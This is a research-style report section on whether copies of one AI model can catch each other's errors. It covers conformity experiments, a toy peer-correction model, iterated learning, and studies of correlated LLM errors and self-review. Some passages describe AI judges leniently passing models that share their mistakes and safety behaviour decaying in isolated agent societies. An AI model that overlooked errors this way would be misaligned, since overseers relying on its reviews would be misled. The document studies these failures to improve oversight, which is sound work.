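### When company makes things worse

In the 1930s the psychologist Muzafer Sherif put people in a dark room and asked them how far a small point of light was moving. The light was stationary, but in complete darkness such a light appears to wander. People judging alone each settled on a typical distance of their own. When they judged together, their answers converged on a common figure, which they kept to when they later judged alone. The group brought their judgments into agreement but did not correct the illusion that the light was moving.

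Sherif's participants had nothing else to go by. In the 1950s, Solomon Asch gave people the easy task of saying which of three lines was as long as a fourth. The other people in the room were actors who sometimes all gave the same wrong answer. On those rounds, participants went along with them about a third of the time. When one other person gave the right answer, participants gave in only about a quarter as often. A lone dissenter can therefore help protect a person who already sees the truth from giving in to the group.

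Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007), in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, brought together 63 Colorado citizens for discussions among like-minded people. Groups from mostly liberal Boulder and groups from mostly conservative Colorado Springs discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. On all three subjects, the liberals became more liberal and the conservatives more conservative. Their anonymous answers moved too, so they were not just performing for the group.

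Psychologists call this *group polarisation*. One explanation is that members of a like-minded group know more arguments for their shared view than against it. Suppose each of six people knows three arguments for a policy and one against it, and no two people know the same ones. During the discussion, each person will hear fifteen new arguments for the policy and five against. Even if all twenty are good arguments, everyone will leave more convinced. People may also move further towards the group's view because they want to be seen as good members.

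### What separates the cases

Becker, Porter and Centola (2019), in *The wisdom of partisan crowds*, expected that networks of people with the same politics might show this effect too. They asked factual questions that partisans tend to answer with bias, then let people see estimates from peers in their own party and revise their answers. The answers became more accurate, and the gap between the two parties narrowed.

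Becker and colleagues asked for numbers that could be right or wrong, whereas Schkade and colleagues asked for opinions about policy. So "worse" in the Colorado study only means more extreme. A group that became more worried about global warming may have come closer to the truth, but the study couldn't measure that. People in the Colorado groups also talked face to face and gave reasons, while those in the partisan networks exchanged only estimates. Seeing another Republican's lower estimate doesn't give anyone a new Republican argument. Because the studies differ in all these ways, comparing them can't show which difference mattered most.

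Still, argument cannot be the whole problem, because it helped people solve the Wason task. The trouble seems more likely to start when a group has plenty of arguments and nothing to test them against. The political scientist James Fishkin's deliberation experiments fit this reading. Colorado Politics (2026) reports on one in which participants discussed immigration after being given evidence, including that undocumented immigrants pay significant taxes and have low crime rates. Support among the Republicans for forcing these immigrants to return to their home countries fell from 79% to 40%. This is a newspaper's account of Fishkin's own findings, and such a large change of opinion does not by itself prove that the participants' judgement improved.

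A group can still make errors when all its members can see an accurate measurement. In *Private Noise and Public Error in Collective Information Acquisition*, Salahshour, Bhargava and colleagues (2026) put 600 people into groups of four and asked them to estimate a room's temperature over 25 rounds, on an unfamiliar scale from 50 to 250. Everyone could see a thermometer that was always right, but the researchers had told participants that it might not be. From the second round on, participants also saw each other's previous estimates, which in two versions of the experiment contained small random errors.

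In one version, each reader saw a separately altered copy of an estimate, as when one person mishears a remark. In the other, the error entered the estimate before the system stored it, so several readers could see the same wrong number. Groups with errors in the common record spent more rounds clustered around a wrong value. This happened because each error reached three readers at once and so did not average out; these groups followed their peers no more strongly than the others did. In a group of four, shared errors give the noise in the group's average signal three times the variance (a measure of spread) that separate errors do. Separate errors sometimes even helped groups correct themselves, compared with groups that saw exact copies of the estimates.

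Suppose the cataloguer and the editor worked from the same notes. If a summary dropped the word "may" from Monday's entry about the forger, both would read a possibility as a fact, and each could then confirm it to the other.

In real groups, unlike experimental ones, people usually choose whom to listen to. Marks, Copland and colleagues (2019), in *Epistemic spillovers*, found that people thought those with similar political views were better at an unrelated task, and turned to them for help even when others were more accurate. So a person who could get good correction may still seek it from someone less reliable.

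### Which of these conditions copies meet

Human anchoring seems to rest on four conditions. Copies of one model only partly meet some of them, and whether they meet others depends on how operators set the copies up.

| Condition | What it does for people | Copies of one model |
|---|---|---|
| Different histories | People make different mistakes and bring different evidence | Partly present: conversations can differ, but training is the same |
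| Separate bodies and interests | One person's mistake need not suit another, who has a reason to object | No separate bodies; operators can assign opposing goals |
| Reputation | Others remember who was wrong, so careless agreement has a cost | Absent unless operators keep a record for each copy |
| A shared world that pushes back | Facts limit how far a group can stray | Present if copies can look things up or run tests; absent in conversation alone |

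The experiments best support the first and last rows. The partisans in the study by Becker and colleagues had much in common, but they had lived separate lives, and their guesses differed enough for the exchange to help. The editor's week among the shipping records is a much smaller difference between minds with identical training. Whether it is enough for an exchange to help depends on how often copies make the same mistakes.

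Separate interests are harder to reproduce than they may appear from the table. An operator can tell the editor to look for faults, and it may look very hard, but a human colleague who expects to share the blame for a false catalogue has their own reason to object. Even an assigned rivalry would weaken if the copies came to think of themselves as a collective.

None of the experiments tested reputation directly, and strangers improved one another's guesses about pennies without it. Reputation probably matters more over months, as people learn to discount praise from a colleague who praises every theory. An operator running copies of a model could log how often each copy's objections turned out to be justified. The log would be less informative about a copy that restarts every morning, since it would mostly measure the model that all the copies share.

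Salahshour and colleagues also ran their thermometer experiment with GPT agents, which gives some direct evidence about how copies behave when they can check their beliefs against the world. The agents became less confident when the social information was noisy, but errors in the common record misled them less than they misled people. The agents were also less prone than people to low first estimates. Seeing an accurate reading may therefore protect AI agents from a false consensus better than it protects people. The museum has no daily reading of the number of forgers, so the cataloguer and the editor would have to devise a test and agree to run it.

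## What mutual correction can and cannot damp, in a simple model

Suppose peer correction works perfectly, so the editor notices the cataloguer's error and says so, and the cataloguer moves towards the editor's view. The simple model below shows how much such a group could achieve. It is an illustration made for this report, not a published result, and its numbers were chosen for convenience.

### Ten peers who pull on one another

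Each peer has a deviation x, its distance from the reference point. Every round, the peer's own loop multiplies x by 1 + g, where g is the loop gain. The group also pulls the peer towards the average deviation of all its members, m, with a strength of k:

new x = (1 + g)x + k(m − x)

To see what happens to the group as a whole, average this rule over all the peers. The pulls cancel, because those above the average come down by as much in total as those below it go up. What remains is

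new m = (1 + g)m

so the average grows at the same rate however strongly the peers influence one another. Subtracting the second line from the first gives each peer's distance from the average:

new (x − m) = (1 + g − k)(x − m)

Peer influence therefore reduces individual drift but has no effect on common drift.

In this example, g = 0.10, k = 0.30, and one of ten peers starts with a deviation of 1 while the others start at 0, so the average is 0.1. In the first round, the deviant peer's own loop raises its deviation to 1.10 and the group pulls it down by 0.27, leaving it at 0.83. The other nine move from 0 to 0.03. Each round, distances from the average shrink by a fifth while the average grows by a tenth. The table shows the deviations after 20 rounds, with two rows for an added outside pull.

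| Set-up | The first peer | The other nine |
|---|---|---|
| One deviant, no contact between peers | 6.73 | 0 |
| One deviant, with contact | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| All ten start at 1, with or without contact | 6.73 | 6.73 |
| One deviant, with contact and an outside pull | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| All ten start at 1, with an outside pull | 0.36 | 0.36 |

The deviant ends up with a much smaller deviation than it would have had alone, but the others end up with larger ones. The ten deviations add up to 6.73 with or without correction, so correction spreads the deviation across the group without reducing the total. It also only delays growth. The average starts at a tenth of the deviant's original deviation, takes about 24 rounds to reach 1, and keeps growing after that. A group of a hundred would take another 24 rounds to reach 1.

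An observer could easily miss this, because the deviant's own deviation falls for about ten rounds, to 0.36, before it starts to rise. Anyone who stopped the experiment at the low point would probably report that peer correction had worked.

The *outside pull* in the last two rows moves every peer towards the reference point by a fraction h of its deviation each round. With h = 0.15, the average is multiplied by 1 + 0.10 − 0.15 = 0.95 each round, so it shrinks even if all ten peers share the same error. The rule Salahshour and colleagues used for their thermometer experiment also combines a pull towards the evidence with a pull towards the peers' estimates.

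### When company is enough

The result depends on the gain being positive and the same for every mind and every size of deviation. If the gain is negative, a deviation shrinks even without company, and company only makes it shrink faster. With g = −0.10, a deviation of 1 falls after 20 rounds to 0.12 for a mind on its own and to 0.01 for a mind in company.

If growth has a ceiling, contact can increase the total damage. Suppose the gain falls steadily to zero as a deviation approaches 5. Without contact, one deviant ends near 5 and the other nine stay at 0. With contact, the nine pick up a little of its deviation, and their own feedback loops amplify it until all ten are near 5. Nine real peers would be unlikely to stay at exactly 0 on their own, but they might at least drift in different directions.

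Peers help most when small deviations shrink on their own and only large ones grow. Suppose the gain is −0.10 below a deviation of 0.5 and +0.10 above it. Nine peers at zero then bring a deviant from 1 to below 0.5 in five rounds, after which everyone recovers. Here the peers prevent runaway drift rather than just delay it, since the deviant's deviation would have kept growing if it were alone. The group can also bring back three deviants out of ten, although that takes more than thirty rounds. Four deviants pull the other six above the threshold.

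Some loops seem to have such a threshold, like the one between the user and the half-sycophantic chatbot in the simulation by Chandra and colleagues. So social anchoring probably works best when the loop has a threshold and the group catches the deviant early.

Peers can also help if they differ in their gains. Control engineers study groups of machines that continually adjust to one another, and call a group's averaged behaviour its *blended dynamics*. *Coherency Analysis in Nonlinear Heterogeneous Power Networks* (2025) treats these adjustments as internal exchanges that should not add to the group's net motion, and they drop out of the average here for the same reason. *Design of heterogeneous multi-agent system for distributed computation* (2021) points out that a group of stable and unstable machines can be stable as a whole if its members influence one another strongly enough. According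 to *A Tool for Analysis and Synthesis of Heterogeneous Multi-agent Systems* (2018), a group with many stable members can tolerate a few malicious ones.

Suppose five of the ten peers have a gain of +0.10 and five have a gain of −0.20. The average gain is −0.05, but with k = 0.30 the group's deviation still grows by about 1% a round, because the peers with positive gain deviate more and so have more effect on the group's deviation. The deviation shrinks once k exceeds 0.40.

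If all the peers have the same gain, averaging leaves it unchanged. Ong and Canyakmaz (2022) prove in *Consensus of Homogeneous Agents with General Linear Dynamics under Switching Communication Networks* that identical machines can reach agreement even when each is unstable. They can then diverge while agreeing perfectly with each other. For copies of one model, much therefore depends on whether a persona or a different history can change the gain, not just the starting point.

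Copies that consult each other only occasionally would respond to old information. *Emergent Behavior Is Robust to Communication Delays* (2026) finds that the blended behaviour persists if the delays are small enough, but develops more slowly.

### Models in which opinions only average

In DeGroot's 1974 model of how people influence each other's opinions, each person repeatedly replaces their opinion with a weighted average of their neighbours' opinions. The ten-peer model is a version of this when g = 0, and its peers converge on their starting average and stay there.

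Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen added stubbornness, a lasting pull towards the opinion each person started with. *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts* (Bause, Niederle and colleagues, 2026) uses a form in which an agent's next belief is a weighted average of its original belief, its current belief and its peers' current beliefs. If the weights are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, two agents that start out 90% and 30% sure of a claim will settle at 66% and 54%. They move closer together, but each stays on its original side of the 60% average.

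In both models, no one's opinion can move outside the range of the starting opinions. *Learning hidden influences in large-scale dynamical social networks* (2020) calls this the *containment property* and mentions resource-allocation experiments in which people's decisions typically obeyed it. This rule prevents runaway drift, but it also prevents the group from correcting an error that everyone starts with. If both agents start out 90% sure of the forger, they stay at 90%. The models leave out anything that could cause runaway drift, so they don't explain why groups avoid it.

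Bause and colleagues report that the Friedkin–Johnsen model describes discussions among language models well, but that its weights change from question to question. Influence tends to go to the agents that are most confident relative to the others, often just one or a few. This helps if confidence reflects competence, but if agents are overconfident when they are wrong, the discussion may do worse than averaging their first answers.

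A confident deviant can undo most of the benefit of having peers in the ten-peer model. If it has 40% of the influence instead of 10%, the value the peers converge to starts at 0.4, and all ten end near 2.7 after 20 rounds instead of 0.7. The delay also falls from 24 rounds to fewer than ten. By Friday the cataloguer is sure of its forger, while the editor has just opened the notes and may have no firm opinion.

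### A belief that the conversation does not show

Pokharel and Dantu (2026) found in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* that discussions among copies of one model can break the containment rule. Three copies read a list of symptoms and gave a probability for each candidate disease. In each of five further rounds, every copy saw its own last answer and one neighbour's, then answered again. The researchers ran ten cases three times each on three open models.

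In one Llama-3.1-70B case, the copies' probability for the correct answer, COVID, rose from about 0.60 to 0.93, which was higher than any copy's starting probability. Llama's probability for the correct answer rose more than ten percentage points above the starting range in 77% of runs, compared with 23% for Qwen3-32B and 27% for gpt-oss-20b.

Pokharel and Dantu explain this with a hidden internal belief that keeps pulling each copy's stated opinion towards it. They call this belief an "anchor", but it is the opposite of an outside anchor because it comes from the model itself. Their rule pulls each copy's opinion towards its neighbours' opinions and towards the hidden belief. For Llama, the pull towards the hidden belief had an average strength of 0.34. If the copies all start at 0.60 and their hidden belief is 0.95, a pull of that strength takes them to 0.91 in five rounds. The neighbours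 contribute nothing because the copies agree from the beginning.

In this account, g no longer drives the movement. The group's position settles at the hidden belief instead of growing without limit, but it may still end up far from every starting opinion. An observer who saw only the conversation could attribute the rise in confidence to good arguments or to an echo chamber.

The evidence for the hidden belief is rather thin. For Llama, the fitted rule predicted 44% of the variation in how opinions changed in runs not used to fit it, compared with about 5% for the DeGroot and Friedkin–Johnsen rules. It did no better than those rules for Qwen and much worse for gpt-oss. The researchers acknowledge that their positive result comes from one model and that they inferred the belief from the answers without finding it inside the network. Five rounds are also too few to distinguish a hidden belief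 from self-reinforcement that slows as a probability approaches 1.

Moving beyond the starting range did not make Llama's groups more reliable. They ended on the correct disease in 43% of runs, compared with 57% for the other two models.

### A chain of learners returns to its prior

*Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) examines what happens when each person learns a language from someone who learned it the same way. The learners in its model share a prior, the probability they give each hypothesis before seeing any data. Each learner uses Bayes' rule to update this prior on the data the previous learner produced, giving a *posterior*. It then picks a hypothesis at random, with the probabilities given by the posterior, and uses it to produce data for the next learner.

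In the cataloguer's museum, for example, suppose there are only two hypotheses, a forger and a tired typist, and every copy starts with a 30% prior for the forger. A copy that believes in the forger writes a suspicious note 80% of the time, and one that believes in the typist does so 20% of the time. The next copy reads one note and nothing else.

1. If the note is suspicious, Bayes' rule gives the forger 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 against 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 for the typist. The posterior for the forger is 63%.
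2. If the note is not suspicious, the numbers are 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 and 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, so the posterior is about 10%.
3. A believer writes the first kind of note 80% of the time, so the copy after a believer believes in the forger with a probability of 0.8 × 63% + 0.2 × 10%, or about 52%.

After two copies the probability is 37%, after three it is 32%, and it settles at the prior of 30%. A chain that starts with a copy convinced of the typist also settles at 30%. The distance from the prior shrinks to about a third at each step, a loop gain of roughly −0.68. The first copy's conviction is one piece of information that weakens each time another copy passes it on, whereas every copy applies the prior again.

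The chain settles at 30% whether or not there was a forger, because the copies use no evidence from the museum. Suppose each copy also examined one real entry from the museum, and entries were suspicious 80% of the time with a forger and 20% without. The chain would then settle near 50% if the forger existed and 18% if he did not. The result would still depend partly on the prior.

Griffiths and Kalish's theorem has exceptions. A hypothesis that passes from learner to learner with no chance of error stays in the chain forever. Also, the chain converges exactly to the prior only if learners pick a hypothesis at random instead of always adopting the most probable one. In the museum, copies that always adopted the most probable hypothesis would believe whatever the last note suggested, and the forger would have a long-run probability of 50% for any prior between 20% and 80%.

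Some evidence suggests that the result extends beyond ideal learners in a single line. *Bias and population structure in the actuation of sound change* (2015) finds that the average also returns to the prior in a population where each learner has one teacher. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) describes an experiment in which people passed on the relationship between two quantities and arrived at a rising straight line within four generations, whatever the first person had seen. It also cites similar effects in learners that do not follow Bayes' rule. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) applies the procedure to language models to find their priors, but warns that neural networks are still far from ideal Bayesian learners.

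If copies of a model behave even roughly like this, the others tend to pull a drifting copy back to the default they all got from training. This helps the cataloguer, as long as that default doesn't already incline the model to suspect forgers.

The same process also preserves a flaw in the default. Suppose a model wrongly believes it is ChatGPT, and one copy works out from its surroundings that it is not. That copy now deviates from the default, so its peers will press it to give up a correct belief just as they would press another copy to give up a mistaken one. Both conversations will look like successful peer correction. The ten-peer model has the same limitation, because its deviations are distances from a reference point and the arithmetic is the same whether or not that point is right.

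### Must an isolated society decay?

*The Devil Behind Moltbook* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the stronger claim that a society of AI agents cannot keep improving itself, remain completely isolated and stay safe all at once. Its title describes safety in such societies as "always vanishing".

The model represents safety as an ideal distribution, which gives every possible output the probability it ought to have by human standards. In each round, the agents produce a limited number of outputs, possibly filter them, and retrain on the result. The society is isolated if its next state depends only on its current state, with no further input from the ideal distribution. In an isolated society, any information about human standards must therefore pass from the ideal distribution to the first generation of agents, then to the second, and so on.

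A theorem called the *data-processing inequality* applies to any chain of this kind. It concerns *mutual information*, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

information about the standard in the next state ≤ information about the standard in the current state

However long the cataloguer and the editor talk, they can't learn anything about the museum that wasn't already in their training, instructions or notes, just as nobody can recover a blurred word by photocopying the page again. This part of the argument is sound, and it limits what social anchoring can do.

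The limit applies to the group as a whole, however, so individual members can still learn from one another, and a majority vote can still correct independent mistakes. The inequality also does not constrain how well agents use what they know. An agent could reread its original instructions, notice that it has been breaking one of them, and stop, without any new information.

More importantly, the inequality rules out a gain in information but does not require a loss. An isolated society that never changed would lose nothing, and neither would one that changed in a way it could exactly reverse. Even a loss of information would not necessarily make the agents less safe, because mutual information measures how much their state reveals about the standard, not whether they follow it. An agent that always did the opposite of what the standard required would still reveal a great deal about it.

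The claim of decay needs four further assumptions:

- *Limited samples.* Each round produces only N outputs, so a rare behaviour may not appear among them.
- *Training on new data only.* The agents retrain on the latest outputs and keep no earlier examples.
- *Forgetting.* If neither a behaviour nor anything similar appears in the data, its expected probability falls by at least a fixed fraction, apart from a small remainder.
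- *Rarity to begin with.* Some part of safe behaviour, together with everything similar to it, has already become so rare that it appears only about once in N outputs.

Under these assumptions, the mechanism is plausible. Suppose the agents produce 1,000 outputs a round, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of showing an agent declining a rare but dangerous request. There is a 37% chance that none of the outputs will show this, in which case retraining does nothing to preserve the behaviour.

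But the forgetting assumption covers only the rounds in which the behaviour is missing. If the agents reproduced the proportions in their data, the behaviour would become more common in the other rounds, to about 1.6 in a thousand on average, and the two effects would cancel. Chance would still eventually eliminate most rare behaviours, including unsafe ones, because a behaviour that vanishes completely cannot return. If nothing favoured either kind, safe behaviour that made up 99% of outputs would have a 99% chance of eventually making up all of them.

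Wang and colleagues also count a loss of variety within safe behaviour as a departure from the standard. That loss may be serious if the lost behaviour was the right response to an emergency, but it is different from agents becoming dangerous. Their theorem does not establish how safe behaviour becomes rare in the first place, and the formal statement that follows it claims only that isolated societies "typically" degrade. Their experiment on a small closed society showed a decline, but one experiment can't show that decline is inevitable.

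Wang and colleagues support the argument with an analogy to thermodynamics, in which safety is a kind of order that a closed system must lose. The analogy is loose, because a group that repeats one stock phrase forever has become more orderly in the statistical sense, yet they list this among the failures.

The assumption about training on new data is the easiest one for operators to change. They could keep the original training examples and mix them into every round, or use a frozen copy of the first model to filter the outputs. Neither measure adds new information about human standards. *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* (2016) explores a related possibility, training designed to stop the shared prior from pulling learners away from their initial hypothesis.

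Wang and colleagues themselves suggest comparing the agents regularly with the original model and restoring an earlier version when they have moved too far from it. If that works, isolation alone does not make decay inevitable. An isolated society can keep its original standard by storing a copy, but the copy will contain any mistakes the original had.

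## Whether peers built from one model notice each other's errors

The editor can help the cataloguer only where their mistakes differ, and the same is true of a stored copy of the original model. To study how often models go wrong in the same places, researchers have mostly given many models the same questions. More recently, they have also had a model review work produced by another copy of it.

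### How much another opinion adds

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet published a theorem about juries. If every voter is right more often than not and errs independently, a majority is more reliable than a single voter and approaches certainty as the group grows. Suppose three peers are each right 70% of the time. All three are right 34.3% of the time and exactly two are right 44.1% of the time, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. With nine peers the figure is 90%. But if voters are wrong more often than not, a majority is less reliable than a single voter. Nine peers who are each right 30% of the time produce a correct majority only 10% of the time.

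Copies of one model can satisfy the independence condition on a single question, because each copy draws its answer separately from the same probabilities. But those probabilities favour the right answer on some questions and a wrong one on others. Suppose the cataloguer's model has a 90% chance of being right on 70 questions out of 100, and a 20% chance on the other 30, where its training favours a wrong answer. One copy will get 69% right on average. A majority vote of nine copies will get nearly all of the 70 right and nearly all of the 30 wrong, or 70.5% right overall. Nine fully independent voters with the same average accuracy would get about 89% right.

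The correlation between two voters' errors, r, is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. In this example it is about 0.48. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, uses a formula from survey statistics to convert such a correlation into an effective number of independent voices:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The formula compares the variance of one vote with the variance of the group's average. If one vote has variance v, the average of n independent votes has variance v/n. A correlation of r between the votes raises this to v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n, and dividing v by that amount gives the effective number. With r = 0.5, ten peers count as 1.8 independent votes and a hundred count as 2.0. No group, however large, can count as more than 1/r. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) points out that the effective number describes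 how much independent information a group provides and does not predict how accurate its majority will be.

### How alike different models' mistakes are

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On a second set of questions, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar errors. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when their companies and architectures were different.

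Random picking is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and people probably fall for the same ones too. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different problem, which is that accurate models often agree simply because they are both usually right. Two unrelated models with 90% accuracy will agree on at least 81% of questions. The paper therefore counts only agreement beyond what the models' accuracy would produce. It sorts 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compares each model with those in its band from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, and harder questions explained little of this trend.

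Kohli tested how such similarity affects a vote. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority view of 100 human annotators served as the right answer. Over 1,000 items, the average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, making the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent voters. Kohli estimated that independent voters with the same individual error patterns would have been right about 94% of the time, but the panel was right 72% of the time, about the same as its best member. All nine models were wrong together on 51 items, while fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine gave the same answer, it was right 91% of the time.

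The highest correlations come from some of the newest models. Hossain and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better of two responses in 400 pairs from RewardBench, a test set for AI judges. Each judge agreed with the reference labels 91% to 93% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Errors were about as correlated between frontier models from different companies (0.42) as between those from the same company (0.40). Differences in ability mattered far more, since the correlation between a frontier model and a small open one was only 0.07.

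High correlations among very accurate judges call for some caution, though, because wrong labels can produce them. Suppose 4% of the labels are wrong and all three judges pick the truly better response in those pairs. If each judge also makes independent mistakes on another 4% of the pairs, their apparent errors will have a correlation of 0.48 even though they share no blind spot. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping up to 10% of the labels hardly changed the correlation for a panel of ten weaker judges. But those judges already disagreed with more than a third of the labels, so a few wrong labels would affect their correlation much less.

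Different models still make some different mistakes. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, calculated that perfect pooling of two models' verdicts would remove 18% to 77% of the better model's errors in spotting faulty answers. This is an upper limit. Perfect pooling counts a question as solved whenever either model is right, so even two people answering by coin toss would halve their error rate.

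The evidence about open-ended writing is less settled. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported strikingly similar outputs both within and between model families. In its best-known example, models were asked for a metaphor about time, and their responses supposedly fell into just two clusters. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, labelled what each response compared time to and did not find the two clusters. They also objected that the original work compared responses to one prompt with responses to unrelated prompts, which meant that much of the measured similarity came from answering the same request. Some similarity remained beyond that, and they leave open whether the hivemind is real.

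### Whether a persona makes a copy different enough

Copies of one model have more in common than any of these pairs. In the nearest measurement, Hossain and colleagues gave two versions of a Qwen model the same further training with different random seeds. The correlation between the two versions' errors was 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models in the same group. Adding the second version raised the group's effective number by only 0.11. True copies have the same seed, so their errors are probably at least as alike when they receive the same input.

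Giving a copy a persona changes its instructions but not its weights. Part of the same research tests how much changing the instructions can achieve. The main panel consisted of five open models, each used as a judge in two ways. The model either picked the better of two responses directly or rated each from 1 to 5, with the higher rating deciding. On RewardBench, the correlation between two judges running on the same model was 0.08 lower than between judges running on different models. On another dataset, it was 0.19 higher.

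Giving two copies of a model different procedures can sometimes make their mistakes differ as much as using two models does, but giving them different personas may not. An editor told to be sceptical may spend longer looking for faults without becoming able to see any new ones. An editor that has to rate every entry for signs of forgery, including entries the cataloguer never mentioned, will at least look at different evidence.

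Schaeffer and colleagues found that prompting reliably increased the measured diversity of one model's responses, although Kim and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wu and colleagues in which changes to prompts and sampling settings did not fix the sameness of one model's outputs. But more varied responses do not necessarily contain more varied mistakes, since nine personas could describe the forger in different styles and all mistakenly believe in him.

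A more direct way to get different perspectives from one model is to alter its activations. Kim and Torr (2025), in *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE*, built on the observation that a leading question changes how accurately a model answers. They compared a model's activations for opposed questions, such as what evidence supports, and what evidence challenges, the view that the flavouring MSG is harmful, to find a direction along which to shift the activations. They then combined the answers of several variants, each shifted by a different amount. They report that this matched or beat debate among copies of one model while using a fraction of the computation.

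One set of weights can therefore produce differences that help correct an error. Here, though, the researchers created the differences deliberately, with a particular bias in mind, and a formula combined the answers, so no variant had to notice another's mistake. Leading questions can also affect the editor. If someone asks it how the forger disguised his handwriting, it starts from the theory that there was a forger. It would do better if asked whether the entries show signs of more than one writer.

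### Leniency towards familiar mistakes

When one AI judges another's work, it marks an error as correct if it makes the same error itself. Goel and colleagues cite research by Panickssery and colleagues (2024) in which language models favoured their own outputs. Using a different model as the judge is an obvious remedy, so Goel and colleagues tested whether judges also favour models that are similar to them.

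Without an answer key, nine models judged the free-text answers that 39 models gave to questions from a set of 8,707. The researchers measured how similar each judge was to each model by comparing their answers to multiple-choice versions of the same questions. Every judge gave higher scores to models that made similar mistakes to its own. Some of the difference in scores was deserved, since models similar to an accurate judge tend to be accurate too. But after the researchers controlled for the models' real accuracy, the correlation between similarity and score was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, one Qwen model marked a smaller Qwen model correct 71% of the time and a Llama model 67% of the time, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice questions (51% against 41%).

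A judge can be lenient in this way without recognising its own style or preferring its relatives. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern when they used one model's answers as the key for marking others. Suppose the judge gets 80 of 100 questions right and a weaker model gets 60 right. Both are wrong on 18 questions, and on 11 of these they give the same wrong answer, which the judge marks as correct. The judge also rejects two correct answers on questions that it got wrong itself. The weaker model therefore scores 69 instead of 60. A copy that always gave the same answers as the judge would score 100, and hiding the models' names would not change either score.

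### What a fresh copy catches

All these correlations come from models without a drifting conversation history. They indicate which mistakes peers would share before any conversation began, and the mistake about the forger may not be among them. That possibility is the best argument for expecting copies to help each other, and experiments on self-review test part of it.

There is some reason to think that models overlook errors just because the errors appear in their own output. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, inserted the same error either into the user's message or into the model's own reply, then let the model continue. A model that read a user's claim that 1 + 1 is 3 corrected it. When the same claim stood in its own reply, it simply stopped there. Tsui defines the *self-correction blind spot* as

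1 − (accuracy after the model's "own" error) / (accuracy after the user's error)

If a model reaches the right answer 80% of the time after a user's error and 28% of the time after its own, its blind spot is 65%, because 28% is 65% lower than 80%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training.

This result favours separate copies over a single copy that writes both characters in one text. A separate editor receives the cataloguer's claims as someone else's words, whereas an editor in the same text would see them as part of its own output. However, Tsui also reduced the blind spot by 89% without a peer, by adding the word "Wait" after the error. He attributes the problem to training data that contain very few examples of self-correction. Data from reasoning models contain many more, so the blind spot is probably smaller in current systems.

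The models could also usually recognise the inserted errors. The benefit was much smaller when Tsui used mistakes in mathematics and factual claims that models had made themselves and left uncorrected. When such a mistake was presented as someone else's, the model caught it only 4.3% to 10.8% of the time. Presenting an error this way seems to help mainly when the model already knows how to avoid it, which is not true of most errors it actually makes.

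Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, tested fresh copies on a more ordinary reviewing job. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, and Song had five errors planted in each. The model then reviewed the work under different conditions, including these three:

| Reviewer | Share of planted errors found | Share of reports that matched a planted error |
|---|---|---|
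| Same conversation, first review | 28% | 26% |
| Same conversation, second review | 23% | 21% |
| Fresh copy that sees only the finished work | 27% | 31% |

The fresh copy was clearly better than a second review in the same conversation, which seems to have produced more noise without finding more errors. The fresh copy also had a small advantage over a first review, entirely because it made fewer unmatched reports, but the difference was not statistically significant. An earlier version of the paper had reported a significant advantage, but the significance disappeared when Song averaged over repeated runs and excluded one run whose records he could not verify.

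A fresh copy could still be valuable if it found different errors. To check this, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared pairs of reviews and measured what share of all the errors they reported appeared in both. The overlap was 52% between two fresh copies and 60% between a fresh copy and a review in the original conversation, so removing the history did not noticeably change which errors the model found. The overlap between Claude and models from other developers was lower, at 37% to 46%.

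This difference affected how much a second review added. In the run that Song compared most closely, one fresh copy of Claude found 56 of the 150 planted errors. Two fresh copies together found 64, while a fresh copy paired with GPT-5.4 found 85. But GPT-5.4 alone also found 64, and two reviews by GPT-5.4 were not significantly worse than the mixed pair. The gain may have come as much from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer as from its being a different model. The fresh copy of Claude did better than GPT-5.4 on code but much worse on tutorials.

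These results are preliminary. Song is the sole author of both preprints, a program decided which reports matched which errors, and the original outputs of the Claude reviews no longer exist. Claude also planted the errors itself. It presumably chose errors it could recognise, which would make its copies look like better reviewers than they would with mistakes it had made unknowingly.

On the other hand, the histories in this experiment were ordinary working conversations, and none contained a theory that had been growing for a week. Losing a badly distorted history should help more than losing a normal one. The earlier measurements of the Assistant Axis also suggest that a copy fresh from another subject would start closer to the default than the cataloguer.

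But a fresh copy keeps that advantage only while it hasn't seen the history. Song's fresh copies saw only the finished work, not the conversation that produced it. The editor reads the notes, so it takes in much of what made the cataloguer drift. To act as a fresh copy, it would have to check a sample of the catalogue entries before reading the notes, and only then compare its conclusions with the cataloguer's.

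## Whether models accept correction for the right reasons

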